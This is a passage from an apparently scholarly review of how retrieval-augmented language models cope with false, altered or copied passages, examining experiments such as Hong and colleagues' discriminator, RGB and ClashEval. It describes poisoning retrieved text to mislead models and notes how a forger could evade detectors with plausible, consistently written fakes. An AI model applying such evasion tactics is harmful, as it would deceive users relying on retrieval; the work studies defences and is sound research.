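In the voting example, suppose that all five groups contain the same story, which is false with probability 0.3. The groups are then all right or all wrong together, so the false answer wins 30% of the time instead of 16%. If half the questions are like this and the other half have independent groups, the false answer wins 23% of the time. At p = 0.6, complete dependence would lower the figure from 68% to 60%. That reduction is little comfort, because copying also makes a high p likely by giving a falsehood more chances to enter clean groups.

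Database researchers studied this problem long before language models were used to read retrieved passages. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) give an example of websites that list the employers of five researchers. A vote among three independent sites gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. When two more sites copy the least accurate of the three, the vote gets three of the five wrong.

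Their remedy is to look for shared mistakes. Accurate sources agree on true facts anyway, but independent sources seldom make the same error. If two independent sources have accuracies A₁ and A₂, and there are n equally likely false values, the probability that they give the same false value is

(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

If two independent sources are each 80% accurate and there are ten possible false values, the probability that they share a false value is 0.4%. If one source copies 80% of its entries from the other, that probability rises 40-fold to about 16%, while the probability that they share a true value rises only from 64% to 77%.

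Comparing sources' mistakes to detect copying works for databases in which the same sources cover many facts. A reader model usually sees each source on only one question, and a new website has no earlier mistakes to compare. Copying can also be indirect. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) lists cases in which several sources copy from one original or copy through an intermediary.

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, since many copies fell outside the sample. Most of the real copies they examined were news agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner.

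They then asked language models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on memory. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For the smaller Llama 3.2, the share rose from 6% to 71%. With ten copies, acceptance fell back to about half for both models. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one story made little difference to either model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three copies, but none when the note was added.

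A retriever does not supply such a note, so the system would have to find the copies itself. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software caught 92% of reprints with small edits, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded. The restatements that did so much damage to FiD and GPT-3.5 are also rewordings, so removing near-identical passages would probably miss them.

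Separating the passages does not make the votes fully independent either, because the same model reads every group. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that agents that share a model or corpus provide less independent information than their number suggests. If GPT-3.5 is already biased toward "Peter Lunn", it may make the same mistake in several groups.

Some defences look for contradictions between passages instead of counting how many agree. Eletter and colleagues' system, MIRAGE, compares sentences across passages and discards those that conflict with better-supported ones. If too much conflict remains, or the support comes from too few websites, the model answers from memory instead. MIRAGE raised GPT-5-mini's factuality score from 54.4 to 80.5 when half the passages were false, and from 37.7 to 73.7 when all of them were. Without retrieval, the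 model scored 70.3.

The method depends on false passages contradicting one another, which was likely in the test because GPT-4o-mini had falsified each passage separately. Eletter and colleagues concede that their system may treat coordinated misinformation as trustworthy. If every site names Peter Lunn as the designer, for example, the system has no contradiction to detect.

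## Fusion-in-Decoder and GPT-3.5 asked to pick out the altered passages

Hong and colleagues tried to make the reader model identify the false passages before it answers, whereas voting and repeated searches leave the model unchanged. They trained FiD to identify these passages with labelled examples and used a prompt to tell GPT-3.5 to do the same.

FiD and GPT-3.5 both received the top five DPR passages for each question. The test set was 1,830 Natural Questions items that suited entity substitution and had the answer in at least one of the five passages. Entity substitution then altered a growing share of the passages, up to a level labeled 35%. FiD's exact match fell from 63.3 to 30.6, and GPT-3.5's from 53.2 to 24.2. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8 with no passages at all, so at the highest level it would have done better without retrieval.

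### What "35%" means

The percentages are of all five passages given with each question, but entity substitution works only on passages that contain the answer. About half of the passages did (50.7%), or 2.5 per question. To alter roughly 35% of all passages, the experimenters had to alter 75% of those that contained the answer. At that level, the average question came with 1.9 altered passages, 0.6 that kept the true answer and 2.5 that gave no answer.

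Many questions had no true passage left. If a question has k answer-bearing passages and each is altered with probability r, all of them are altered with probability r^k. The average of r^k over many questions is never lower than r raised to the average k, so at the highest level

share of questions with no true passage ≥ 0.75^2.5 ≈ 0.49

On about half the questions, every passage that gave an answer gave a false one. The passages therefore contained no conflict between a true and a false answer, and the model could be right only from memory. By the same formula, this happened on at least 18% of questions at the level labeled 25%, and on 5% at the level labeled 15%.

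The imaginary reader that picks one answer-bearing passage at random is again a useful comparison. If a false passage always makes it answer wrongly, its score is the clean score multiplied by 1 − r.

| Level | Answer-bearing passages altered | FiD | FiD, blind choice | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, blind choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| 15% | 30% | 47.7 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
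| 25% | 50% | 40.0 | 31.8 | 37.8 | 26.7 |
| 35% | 75% | 30.6 | 15.9 | 24.2 | 13.4 |

Both models beat random guessing at every level. Knowledge from training probably helped GPT-3.5, and some of the substitutes were absurd enough to steer either model away from them. The false passages may also have contradicted each other. If the software drew a new random name for each passage, as the published description suggests, only the true name was likely to appear in several passages, and a model influenced by repetition would favour it.

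The word "gullible" in the paper's title is therefore only partly fair. A model with no information about the Orrin Viaduct beyond two passages naming false designers cannot identify Thomas Hale as the designer. GPT-3.5, however, answered 36.8% of the questions correctly without passages and 24.2% with the most heavily altered ones, so the passages must have led it away from a correct answer on at least 12.6% of questions. The true figure is higher if any of its remaining correct answers came from the passages.

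With half the answer-bearing passages altered, retrieval raised GPT-3.5's score by only one point, from 36.8 to 37.8. *Discern and Answer* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a poster on the same experiments, concludes that it is better to rely on parametric knowledge alone when the passages are severely contaminated. That holds for GPT-3.5 but not for FiD, which scored only 14.7 without passages and so gained from reading them even at the highest level of contamination. A system following this advice would also need a way to tell how contaminated its passages were.

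### False passages written by GPT-4

Entity substitution leaves visible traces. In one example from Hong and colleagues, Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with "his wife Gaye Raymond", because the software replaced the name of the real founder, Roy Raymond, but not his wife's. In another, it replaced the year 1995 with a random date expression and produced the "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season". Occasionally the altered passage is still true, as when "Mark Twain" replaces "Samuel Clemens".

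To get more realistic conflicts, the group built a second set of altered passages, called *MacNoise*. They told a language model that it was a novelist and should rewrite a passage so that it gave a different answer to the question. The new passage had to be about as long as the original and leave out the original answer or, if that was impossible, deny it. GPT-4 wrote the test passages, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model, wrote the training passages.

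GPT-4's version of the Victoria's Secret passage names John Thompson as the founder, renames his wife Gaye Thompson and adjusts the rest of the story to match. Hong and colleagues checked a sample of 146 rewritten passages by hand and found none in which the new answer conflicted with the surrounding text, whereas 27.5% of the passages made by entity substitution had such a mismatch. Only 91.8% of GPT-4's passages were counterfactual, though, compared with 100% of those made by entity substitution.

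In one of the printed examples, a rewritten passage is labelled false although its answer is true. The dataset gives 1995 as the last year the Buffalo Bills won their division. In GPT-4's passage, they won it in 2020 with 13 wins and 3 defeats, which is correct. The dataset is based on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the experiment still treats "1995" as the right answer.

The table compares exact match for the two kinds of alteration on 256 development questions. The group kept the sample small because of the cost of GPT-3.5.

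| Reader and kind of alteration | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, entity substitution | 62.5 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 28.1 |
| FiD, MacNoise | 62.5 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 28.5 |
| GPT-3.5, entity substitution | 50.4 | 40.2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MacNoise | 50.4 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |

GPT-3.5 did worse on MacNoise than on entity substitution at every level, but FiD did better on MacNoise at the lowest level. At that level, the average question came with 1.7 true answer-bearing passages and 0.7 altered ones, yet GPT-3.5 scored 28.5, below both the 32.0 it reached on these questions with no passages and the 34.7 that blind choice would have given. With 256 questions, the standard error is nearly 3 points, so the 6-point shortfall from blind choice could be partly chance, but GPT-3.5 had clearly lost the advantage over blind choice that it had with entity substitution (40.2 against 34.7).

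Hong and colleagues attribute the difficulty of MacNoise to its realism. That explains why GPT-3.5 did worse on it than on passages containing an implausible name, but realism alone would not make a false passage more persuasive than a true one. The false passages may have been more persuasive because the prompt required each rewritten passage to answer the question. A Wikipedia passage often mentions the answer only in passing, while a passage written around the question tends to state it outright, like the restatements that did so much harm in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. GPT-3.5 may also be biased toward text from a related model. Neither explanation has been tested here, and FiD's results show that not every reader model has such a bias.

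### A discriminator on Fusion-in-Decoder's encoder

FiD's ordinary loss gives it no training signal about false passages, so Hong and colleagues added a *discriminator*, a single-layer network that takes the encoder's output for one passage and computes the probability that someone has altered it. They argue that a single layer is enough because the encoder has already processed the text. They trained the discriminator, the encoder and the decoder together on questions whose passages they had partly altered, with a label on each passage and the true answer as the reference.

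The training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

L_qa is FiD's ordinary loss, −log p(y | H). L_bce, the binary cross-entropy, scores the verdict on each passage. If p_m is the discriminator's probability that passage m has been altered, and t_m is 1 for an altered passage and 0 for an original, then over M passages

L_bce = −(1/M) Σ_m [ t_m log p_m + (1 − t_m) log(1 − p_m) ]

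Suppose the discriminator gives the Lunn passage a probability of 0.8 and the Hale and arches passages 0.1 each. The losses are 0.223, 0.105 and 0.105, which average 0.145.

When few passages are altered, a discriminator can keep this average low by giving every passage a low probability. The contrastive loss works against that by comparing the passages for one question with each other:

L_contra = −log [ Σ_altered exp(p_m) / Σ_all exp(p_m) ]

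With the same probabilities in the viaduct example, this loss is 0.69. If all three passages had the same probability, it would be 1.10, however low that probability was. The loss falls only when the altered passage scores higher than the originals.

The discriminator affects the answer through the encoder, without removing any passage. Training pushes the encoder to include signs of alteration in its vectors, and the decoder can then learn to give altered passages less weight. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with two selected questions, which don't establish how often it happens. In one, the ordinary FiD's decoder attended to the substituted name, Perez Hilton, while the version with the discriminator attended to the original, Gorsuch.

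On the test set, the discriminator raised FiD's exact match by 4.1 points at the lowest level of alteration, 5.6 at the middle level and 5.8 at the highest, where the score went from 30.6 to 36.4. On clean passages the score barely changed, at 63.2 with the discriminator and 63.3 without it. The gains on MacNoise were much smaller, at 1.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points, or between three and six more correct answers out of 256.

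In an ablation, the group trained versions with some of the losses left out, which gives some idea of where the gains come from. The ordinary FiD scored 38.2 on the development questions, averaged over the three levels. Adding only L_bce raised that to 43.0, adding only L_contra to 42.6, and adding both to 44.3. Using both rather than L_bce alone gave about ten more correct answers out of 768, and each model was trained with only one random seed, so this is weak support for using all three losses.

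The quality of FiD's answers depended only loosely on how well the discriminator detected altered passages. With L_contra alone, the discriminator's F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 68.5, against 77.3 with L_bce alone, yet FiD's answers were nearly as good. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on altered passages with the true answer as the reference, a kind of example that clean data does not include. Testing this would require an FiD trained on the same altered passages with L_qa alone. Hong and colleagues do not make clear whether they trained their ordinary FiD on altered or clean passages. If they used altered ones, that could also explain why it did so much better than blind choice, while FiD did no better than blind choice in Chen and colleagues' experiment with a hundred passages.

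The conditions also favoured the discriminator, because the group trained a separate model for each level of alteration and each model had learned how common altered passages would be in its test. They defend this by saying that a developer could estimate the share of misleading text by sampling the web, but elsewhere in the paper they describe that share as unknown, changeable and different from source to source.

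### GPT-3.5's own verdicts

GPT-3.5 received no training for the task. Its prompt contained the five passages, a warning that some might contain wrong information, and an instruction to find and ignore those passages. A solved example showed the expected format, which was a line listing the altered passages and the ones to use instead, followed by the answer.

The table shows how accurately both readers identified altered passages on Natural Questions, in per cent. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were altered, and recall is the share of altered passages that the reader flagged.

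| Kind of alteration | Level | FiD precision | FiD recall | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-3.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity substitution | 15% | 93.5 | 61.9 | 21.0 | 51.2 |
| Entity substitution | 25% | 95.8 | 64.8 | 32.3 | 51.0 |
| Entity substitution | 35% | 97.1 | 69.5 | 43.4 | 50.5 |
| MacNoise | 15% | 97.6 | 63.4 | 17.7 | 50.9 |
| MacNoise | 25% | 96.6 | 63.1 | 26.1 | 49.9 |
| MacNoise | 35% | 96.3 | 69.3 | 37.9 | 50.9 |

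FiD's discriminator was nearly always right when it flagged a passage, but it missed about a third of the altered ones. GPT-3.5's figures look like guessing. If a reader flags passages at random with probability f, and a share a of them is altered, then

precision = a·f / (a·f + (1 − a)·f) = a

recall = f

A model that guessed with even odds whether each passage was altered would have a recall of 50% and a precision equal to the share of passages that were altered. GPT-3.5's results on MacNoise were close to this. Its precision was 18, 26 and 38% when 15, 25 and 35% of passages were altered, and its recall stayed within one percentage point of 50%.

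With entity substitution, it did slightly better than chance. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about half of the altered passages and 34–40% of the unaltered ones. That difference is real over 9,150 passages, but too small to be much use on a single question.

GPT-3.5 was also less precise than an informed guesser would be. Only passages that contain an answer can be altered, so a reader that noticed a disagreement about who designed the viaduct, but had no idea who was right, could guess only among the passages that name a designer. Its precision would be about 30, 50 and 75% at the three levels. GPT-3.5 had 21, 32 and 43%, so it must have flagged many passages that gave no answer. It could compare the passages, but its verdicts show little sign that it did so even to find where they disagreed.

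The solved examples may be partly responsible. GPT-3.5 was given one at a time, and the number of altered passages varied between examples. If it imitated the example, it might have listed a similar number of passages whatever they contained, which would have kept its recall about the same throughout. The results therefore show that this prompt did not produce useful judgements from GPT-3.5, and a different prompt might have done better.

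### Passing the verdicts on

Since FiD could detect altered passages and GPT-3.5 had more factual knowledge, Hong and colleagues combined them. They ran FiD's discriminator on the five passages and put its verdict in GPT-3.5's prompt, in place of the one GPT-3.5 would otherwise have written. If the discriminator flagged passages 3 and 5, the prompt listed those as altered and passages 1, 2 and 4 as the ones to derive the answer from. All five passages remained in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 wrote only the answer.

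The table shows exact match on the test set with entity substitution.

| Verdicts in the prompt | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5's own | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| FiD's | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

FiD's verdicts added 3 to 4 points at every level. They also narrowed the gap between GPT-3.5's results with the best and worst of the five solved examples tested. *Discern and Answer* attributes the smaller effect of GPT-3.5's own verdicts to the model's poor detection of altered passages.

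The first column casts doubt on that account. Clean passages contain no alterations to detect, yet FiD's verdicts still raised the score by 3.1 points, which is most of the gain they produced anywhere else. At least part of the benefit must come from something other than rejecting false passages.

The figures above combine five runs of GPT-3.5, each with a different solved example, but single runs show the same pattern. With one run, the average over the four levels was 37.7 without verdicts, 40.9 with GPT-3.5's own and 42.3 with FiD's. GPT-3.5's verdicts were little better than guesses but still added 3.3 points, compared with 4.6 for FiD's accurate ones. On MacNoise, where GPT-3.5's detection was worst, its verdicts raised exact match on Natural Questions by 7.8, 4.7 and 3.5 points, compared with 8.6, 6.3 and 5.5 for FiD's.

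One possible reason is that an instruction to ignore some of the passages, even the wrong ones, makes GPT-3.5 rely more on its memory, which was more reliable than the passages in several of these tests. Another is that the extra line makes the model sort through the passages before it answers. The warning alone is a less likely cause, because the one in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* had no clear effect.

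Accurate verdicts mattered more on TriviaQA. With MacNoise passages, GPT-3.5's own verdicts raised its score by 2 to 3 points, while FiD's raised it by 7, 8 and 10 points as the share of altered passages grew. This increase would be expected if FiD's verdicts helped GPT-3.5 avoid the altered passages. But they also added 4.3 points on clean passages, so even on this dataset some of the gain comes from something else.

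At the highest level on Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 with FiD's verdicts scored 28.6, well below the 36.8 it scored from memory. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's limited recall and GPT-3.5's tendency to follow whatever is in its prompt. The passage counts support the first explanation. The test set had about 3,470 altered passages at this level and 1,165 true ones with the answer. The discriminator missed 31% of the altered ones, or roughly 1,060. Even if GPT-3.5 had ignored every flagged passage, nearly half of the remaining answers in its prompts would have been false.

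Better recall would not have solved the whole problem, because on about half the questions every passage that originally contained the answer had been altered. If the discriminator flags both Lunn passages and only the arches passage is left, GPT-3.5 is still under instruction to derive the designer's name from a description of the arches. An instruction to answer from memory in such cases might have recovered some of the loss.

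### Truth or the marks of editing

When FiD's discriminator flags a passage as altered, it is right about 95% of the time. The labels depend only on whether the experimenters had edited a passage, so an original passage with a mistake in it counts as genuine, and the accurate report on the Buffalo Bills counts as altered. A model can fit such labels by learning facts, by learning what edited text looks like, or both, so the 95% figure doesn't establish that FiD can learn to tell true statements from false ones.

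The discriminator receives each passage separately, so it computes the same probability for the Lunn passage whether or not the Hale passage is among the five. Contradictions between passages therefore do not affect its output, which depends only on knowledge stored in the weights and on clues within the passage.

This FiD has 220 million parameters and modest stored knowledge, answering 14.7% of the test questions correctly without passages, yet the discriminator detected 62–69% of the substitutions. Recognising a wrong name is easier than recalling the right one, so the model may have learned that Patrick Denham has no connection with lingerie without being able to name Roy Raymond. Clues within the passage could have helped with entity substitution, but the mismatches the experimenters counted affected only 27.5% of those passages, so the discriminator must also have used subtler clues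 or some factual knowledge.

MacNoise has none of these mismatches, and the discriminator's precision and recall were just as high. This could mean that it relied on the content, but GPT-4's rewriting also introduced stylistic differences that it could have used. The original passages are 100-word slices of Wikipedia and often stop mid-sentence. The one about Victoria's Secret breaks off at "Newsweek reported him looking back on the", and the entity substitution keeps that ending. GPT-4's version ends with a complete sentence about the company's place in American retail. The prompt also required correct punctuation and a "completely different style" from the original. Hong and colleagues asked for passages of similar length so that the discriminator couldn't rely on length, but the rewritten ones still averaged 123 words against 106.

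The discriminator caught two-thirds of the rewritten passages. If a tidy ending were the only clue, it should have caught nearly all of them. It may have learned a weaker stylistic cue or combined several, but we can't tell which from its recall alone.

Hong and colleagues trained the discriminator on Natural Questions and tested it on altered passages for TriviaQA, which it had never seen. FiD's exact match rose by 2.4, 4.7 and 5.5 points at the three levels, and GPT-3.5 with FiD's verdicts also improved. The discriminator's precision fell to between 80 and 94%, and its recall to about 58%. Hong and colleagues take these results as a sign that the discriminator does not rely on shortcuts or memorisation.

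The test rules out a discriminator that had merely memorised the names in its training set. It is much weaker evidence against one that detects editing marks, which would also pass, because the same software made the substitutions in the same way, in passages from the same encyclopedia. A mismatched name stands out as much in a passage about a quiz question as in one about a Google query.

A better test keeps the questions the same and changes how the passages are altered. The group trained one discriminator on entity substitutions, one on MacNoise and one on both, and tested each on both kinds. They conclude that a discriminator needs joint training to handle both, and they give this as a reason to collect both kinds of data. The need for joint training is also evidence that the discriminator had not learned to recognise truth. "Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret" and "John Thompson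 founded Victoria's Secret" both name the wrong founder, so a model that checked the name against its memory would not need separate training for each.

This is not conclusive, because a model that can distinguish true passages from false ones might still make mistakes when the style is unfamiliar. But the detectors in *CONTRAQA* and *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* also seemed to recognise traces of particular fakes rather than falsehood. On balance, the discriminator seems to have learned mostly to recognise particular kinds of editing, perhaps with some help from stored facts.

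Two simple controls would show more clearly whether a discriminator detects false content or only signs of editing. GPT-4 could rewrite the original passages in the same style without changing the answer, and a discriminator that flagged these would be reacting to style. For entity substitution, the software could replace a name with a true alternative, such as "Mark Twain" for "Samuel Clemens", so that the passage shows signs of editing but is still true.

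The distinction matters a great deal if the forger can choose the method, but less to someone who wants to remove a known kind of fake and can collect examples of it. A forger could write a new article on the Orrin Viaduct in the usual encyclopedic style and name Lunn as the designer throughout, which would leave no mismatched names. A retrieval system would cut that article into 100-word passages that stop mid-sentence, just like the genuine ones.

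## Later chat models given a false passage that contradicts what they know

GPT-3.5 could not answer most of Hong and colleagues' questions without passages, so it usually had no correct answer of its own for a false passage to contradict. Later researchers used instruction-tuned chat models and often chose questions that these models already answered correctly. They could then test directly whether a model that answers "Thomas Hale" without a passage still does so when given one that names Peter Lunn.

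### Warned and still misled

Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) generate questions it could already answer. They checked the answers by hand, retrieved documents for each question and replaced the right answer in them with a wrong one. This gave 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese for their benchmark, RGB. Each model received five documents per question and a warning that they might contain errors. If it found any, it was supposed to output a fixed sentence reporting factual errors and then give the right answer.

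The table shows the results in per cent. It covers only the two models, of the six the group tested, that answered more than 70% of the questions unaided.

| Model and language | Correct without documents | Correct with false documents | Errors detected | Detected errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89 | 9 | 7 | 57 |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91 | 17 | 3 | 33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77 | 12 | 4 | 25 |

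The correction rates in the last column look respectable only because they are shares of very small numbers: four questions out of seven, one out of three and one out of four. In English, ChatGPT apparently gave at least five of its nine correct answers without reporting any error in the documents. RGB did not test the models without the warning, so its results don't show whether the warning helped.

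Chen, Lin and colleagues do not state whether they altered all five documents. If they replaced the answer wherever it appeared, as their description suggests, no document gave the correct answer and the only conflict was with the model's memory. They also point out that retrieval is normally meant to supply knowledge the model lacks, so having the model correct the documents runs against the system's purpose.

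Models resist a false passage more easily when it is crudely made. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first had each of eight models answer questions without passages and write a short text supporting each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a text supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped questions where either text failed to support its answer, or where a model changed its answer after reading its own text. To simplify scoring, they had the models choose between the remembered answer, the opposing one and "uncertain".

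The group also made opposing texts by entity substitution for comparison. One said that London was the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The models often answered from memory despite such texts, and the larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna did so more than the smaller ones. The models tended to follow the fluent texts instead. When given two fluent texts and none supporting the remembered answer, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 one of 8.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

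This agrees with GPT-3.5's poorer results on GPT-4's rewritten passages than on entity substitution. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the coherence of the new texts, but these texts also add invented evidence, which entity substitution does not. In their passage naming Néma as the capital of France, the invented evidence includes a listing on an official government website, a royal palace and the seat of government.

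The ratio measures how firmly a model keeps to its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so a low ratio here does not always mean that the model accepted a false claim. GPT-4's unaided answers on PopQA were wrong 48.7% of the time, and the experimenters deliberately kept wrong answers in the test. In one printed example, the remembered answer names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, while the opposing text correctly names Otto Preminger.

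### How wrong the passage is and how sure the model is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) included cases where the passage is right and the model's own answer is wrong, because a test with only false passages would reward a model for ignoring everything it reads. They had GPT-4o write nearly 1,300 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, each with a document that answers it. They then altered the answer in each document by varying amounts. They changed doses and other quantities to between a tenth and ten times the true value, and changed names to three degrees, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

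In the main test, each model saw one document at a time, so nothing in the text contradicted a false value. The first two columns of figures below cover cases where only the model's unaided answer was right, and the third covers cases where only the document was right. The last column is the average of the first and third. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Copied the false value | Used the right document | Overall accuracy |
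|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 50.0 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives copying rates exactly half as large, apparently because it divides by both kinds of case together.)

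A model that always copied the document, or always answered from memory, would score 50% overall. Llama 3 scored no higher than that, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored barely higher. Claude Opus and GPT-4o answered almost the same share of questions correctly without a document (46.3% and 46.7%) and were equally good at using a correct one. But GPT-4o copied false values about twice as often as Claude Opus, a difference that the amount of stored knowledge cannot explain.

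All the models copied the false value less often as it moved further from the truth. In one example, GPT-4o's unaided answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the original document and 45 mg from an altered one, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This protects against misprints and absurd substitutions, but a forger can get around it by choosing a value that is only slightly wrong, or by naming a designer who could plausibly have built the Orrin Viaduct.

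The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu, Wu and Zou measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer a model gave without the document, for the three models whose token probabilities were available. For each 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Going from no confidence to complete confidence would therefore lower that share by only about 10 to 45 points, and a model that is nearly certain of its own answer can still copy the document's.

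A system can still use that relation by asking the question twice, with and without the document, and keeping whichever answer has the higher probability. Comparing raw probabilities favours the document, because nearly all answers given with a document have very high probabilities. Wu, Wu and Zou therefore also compared how each probability ranked among those of the model's other answers given under the same condition. Suppose a model gives "Thomas Hale" a probability of 0.80 without a document and "Peter Lunn" 0.95 after reading the Lunn passage. If 0.80 is higher than 80% of its probabilities without a document, but 0.95 is higher than only 40% of its probabilities with one, the system keeps "Thomas Hale".

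Comparing raw probabilities raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%, and comparing ranks raised it to 75.4%. With ranks, GPT-4o copied the false value in about 21% of cases where only its memory was right, down from 61%. But it also kept its own wrong answer in about 17% of cases where only the document was right, up from 4%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of the retrieved documents are false. In ClashEval, half the scored cases had a wrong document, far more than an ordinary search should return.

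### A text on each side

Xie and colleagues also gave the models texts supporting both answers. The table shows the memorization ratio on PopQA, in per cent, for different mixtures of these texts. The blind choice again represents a reader with no preference between the texts.

| Texts supporting memory | Texts opposing it | Blind choice | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
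| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 33 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 67 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

Xie and colleagues describe the higher ratios in mixed sets as a strong confirmation bias, since the models move back towards their remembered answer once a text supports it. Most of that movement would occur without any bias. The blind reader goes from 0 to 50% when a supporting text replaces one opposing text, and ChatGPT reached only 43.0%. ChatGPT did favour its remembered answer when there were two texts on each side, but some of the added texts came from Wikipedia, so the source of the texts changed as well as their number.

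GPT-4's results are better evidence for the claim, because it exceeded the blind reader in every mixed set. But GPT-4 wrote the supporting text and ChatGPT wrote the opposing one, so GPT-4 may have preferred its own style or the better text, rather than the remembered answer. When ChatGPT had to choose between two texts it had written, one on each side, it showed no preference for the remembered answer.

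GPT-4 kept to its memory most often on questions about popular subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, with a ratio of about 80% for the most popular. Popularity is a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in the training data, so this result fits the effect of confidence in ClashEval.

The order of the texts greatly changed the results for some models. With one text on each side, Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the supporting text came first and 82.8% when it came last. The ratio for Google's PaLM 2 rose from 38.6% to 72.2%, while GPT-4's changed by less than two points. An experimenter who doesn't vary the order could mistake a preference for the last text for a preference for memory or truth.

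In a smaller ClashEval test, Wu, Wu and Zou added four similar documents to the altered one. GPT-4o's rate of copying the false value fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, and Claude Opus's fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. They do not report whether the added documents contained the true answer. If some did, the passages contradicted each other and the models had textual support for their memory; otherwise, the extra text merely diluted the false value. There is some evidence for dilution, because Claude Opus also used the original document less often when it was right, in 77.8% of cases, down from 90.1%.

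### When copying the false passage is correct

The same resistance counts as a fault when a test rewards the model for following its passage. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) uses this scoring rule in its counterfactual task. The model reads a text that contradicts common sense or established fact, such as the subtitle's example of a moon made of marshmallows, and the correct answer is the one the text supports. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, contradictory documents form a separate task in which the model should report the conflict, so the counterfactual task tests only conflicts between a false text and the model's memory.

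*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reprints the scores and notes that more powerful models often did worse. Llama 3.1 scored 68.5% with 8 billion parameters and 55.2% with 70 billion. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 57.1% and GPT-4-turbo 41.2%, the lowest score listed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a large exception at 73.9%, about as high as the small Mistral 7B.

GPT-4-turbo's result would look like a strength in RGB, where the aim is to keep to the truth. Subtracting a score on one benchmark from 100 does not give the score on the other, because a model that fails to follow the text may have given the true answer or a third answer. Still, the aims of keeping to the truth and following the text do conflict. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the text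 they are given.

Whether a model should follow the passage or its own knowledge depends on the request, and some evidence suggests that models can adjust to it. Wu, Wu and Zou found that GPT-4 followed the document less when asked to use reasonable judgment than when told to follow it strictly. A benchmark with only one kind of instruction cannot measure this adjustment, and a model that scores high on it may behave the same way whatever the instruction.

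### Answers that are consistent but easily changed

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is another way to measure its confidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, argue that a model can give the right answer every time and still abandon it easily, because it has stored the fact in isolation. Their remedy is to ask about related facts as well. The score for a fact is

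S = p₀ × (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the share of sampled answers to the main question that are right, and p₁ to p_m are the same shares for m related questions, usually about eight.

Suppose a model always names Thomas Hale as the designer, and answers three further questions about him correctly 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Its score is 0.42. With 90% on all three, it would be 0.90. Because the calculation multiplies these rates, a model that always gets one of the related questions wrong scores zero.

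The experimenters tested four openly available models on questions that each model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They compared the lowest-scoring 35% of these questions with the highest-scoring 35%. Before each question, the model read either answers attributed to other AI agents or a text attributed to a source such as a friend, a blog or an academic paper.

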